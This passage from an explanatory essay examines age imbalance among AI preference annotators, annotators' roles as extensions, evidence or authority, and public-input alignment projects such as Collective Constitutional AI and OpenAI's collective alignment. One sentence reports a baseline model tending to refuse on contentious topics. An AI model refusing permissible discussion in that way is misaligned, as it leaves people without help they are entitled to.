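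Disparity between groups can shrink because a model's agreement with neglected groups rises or because its agreement with other groups falls. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the model had matched poorly and fell slightly for some it had matched well. Agreement rates for each age group, before and after the correction, would show how much of the reduction came from better agreement with neglected groups.

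Equal scores are reasonable when a question is a matter of opinion, such as whether to legalize internet gambling, and the developer wants the assistant to stay neutral, but not when one answer is better. Suppose GPT-4o recommends putting all of someone's savings into one company's shares when it plays a 20-year-old, and a broad fund when it plays a 70-year-old. If 70% of people in every age group prefer the fund, equal scores would misrepresent the preferences of every group.

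Li and colleagues also acknowledge that such artificial pairs may not reflect real conflicts of values. FaRM could remove a preference against GPT-4o's caricature of older people and still leave the reward model poor at predicting what older people want.

### Is a young pool a fault?

All these methods assume that a young pool needs correcting. Coyne argues that whether it does depends on the annotators' role, and distinguishes three such roles.

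If annotators are **extensions** of the designers, their job is to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge. InstructGPT's developers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. Coyne thinks concerns about representation are misplaced when annotators have this role. A young pool would be a problem only if it reproduced the designers' judgements badly. That could happen if the designers wanted an assistant that suits older users, because young annotators might not know what older users want.

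Annotators can also provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Expertise matters more than age when the question is the correct dose of a medicine. Coyne favours diversity over exact proportions when the question is whether a reply could cause harm, because people may recognize dangers that others overlook. Someone living on a pension may see a risk in savings advice that a 25-year-old misses, and a few such people may be enough to reveal it. But if the aim is to learn what the public prefers, a young pool is a biased sample, as it would be in an opinion poll, and reweighting is a natural remedy.

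In the third role, annotators have **authority** as representatives, so their decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it disagrees. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which must be selected randomly or representatively and needs the developer's consent. A pool of young people who happened to sign up has no such authority, even if its choices match the public's. Reweighting helps less here, because giving an older annotator 2.5 votes corrects the totals without giving other older people a chance to take part. Removing annotators for disagreeing with the developer would also undermine their authority.

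Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions. Designers could decide the assistant's tone, while a representative group could decide how it handles political controversies. The savings question would need more than one role, because how often single companies fail is a matter of fact, while how much risk is acceptable depends on people's values. Coyne leaves open how much each part should count towards the final score.

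Annotators' instructions should also depend on their role. An annotator told only to choose the "better" answer might follow personal taste, guess what the company wants or imagine what most people would say. Which of these they do can affect the age differences in the data. In Lerner and colleagues' results table, the age difference reversed when people guessed the average American's view instead of giving their own.

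### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public what their models should do, instead of relying only on hired annotators. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a two-week process on the risks of AI, held in June 2023 with 1,000 Americans chosen to be demographically representative. OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results, but the participants set priorities for governance rather than labelling answers.

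In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public supplied the principles that a language model used to judge answers. Compared with a baseline model, the trained model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively, while the baseline tended to refuse. Public principles can reduce the need for representative annotators, but a model still has to interpret them. For example, "give balanced advice" does not specify how cautious savings advice should be.

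For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

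OpenAI describes the participants as varied in age but reports agreement by topic, not by age group, so an average of 80% could include a considerable difference between age groups. If a tenth of the participants were over 65 and agreed only 60% of the time, the average would still be 80% if everyone else agreed about 82% of the time. The project also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Everyone had to read English, which could have excluded many older people in some of the countries.

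OpenAI adopted some of the changes participants' answers suggested, postponed others and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence but had no authority. Coyne warns that a company can seem to hand responsibility to the public while keeping most of the control. OpenAI acknowledged doubts about legitimacy, and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

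OpenAI has continued this work, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback it is investing in. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI dataset that pairs contested prompts with the criteria people used to judge the answers. Scores based on these criteria predicted held-out rankings. If researchers can link the criteria to participants' ages, they could check whether older people who choose a cautious answer choose it for its advice or its style.
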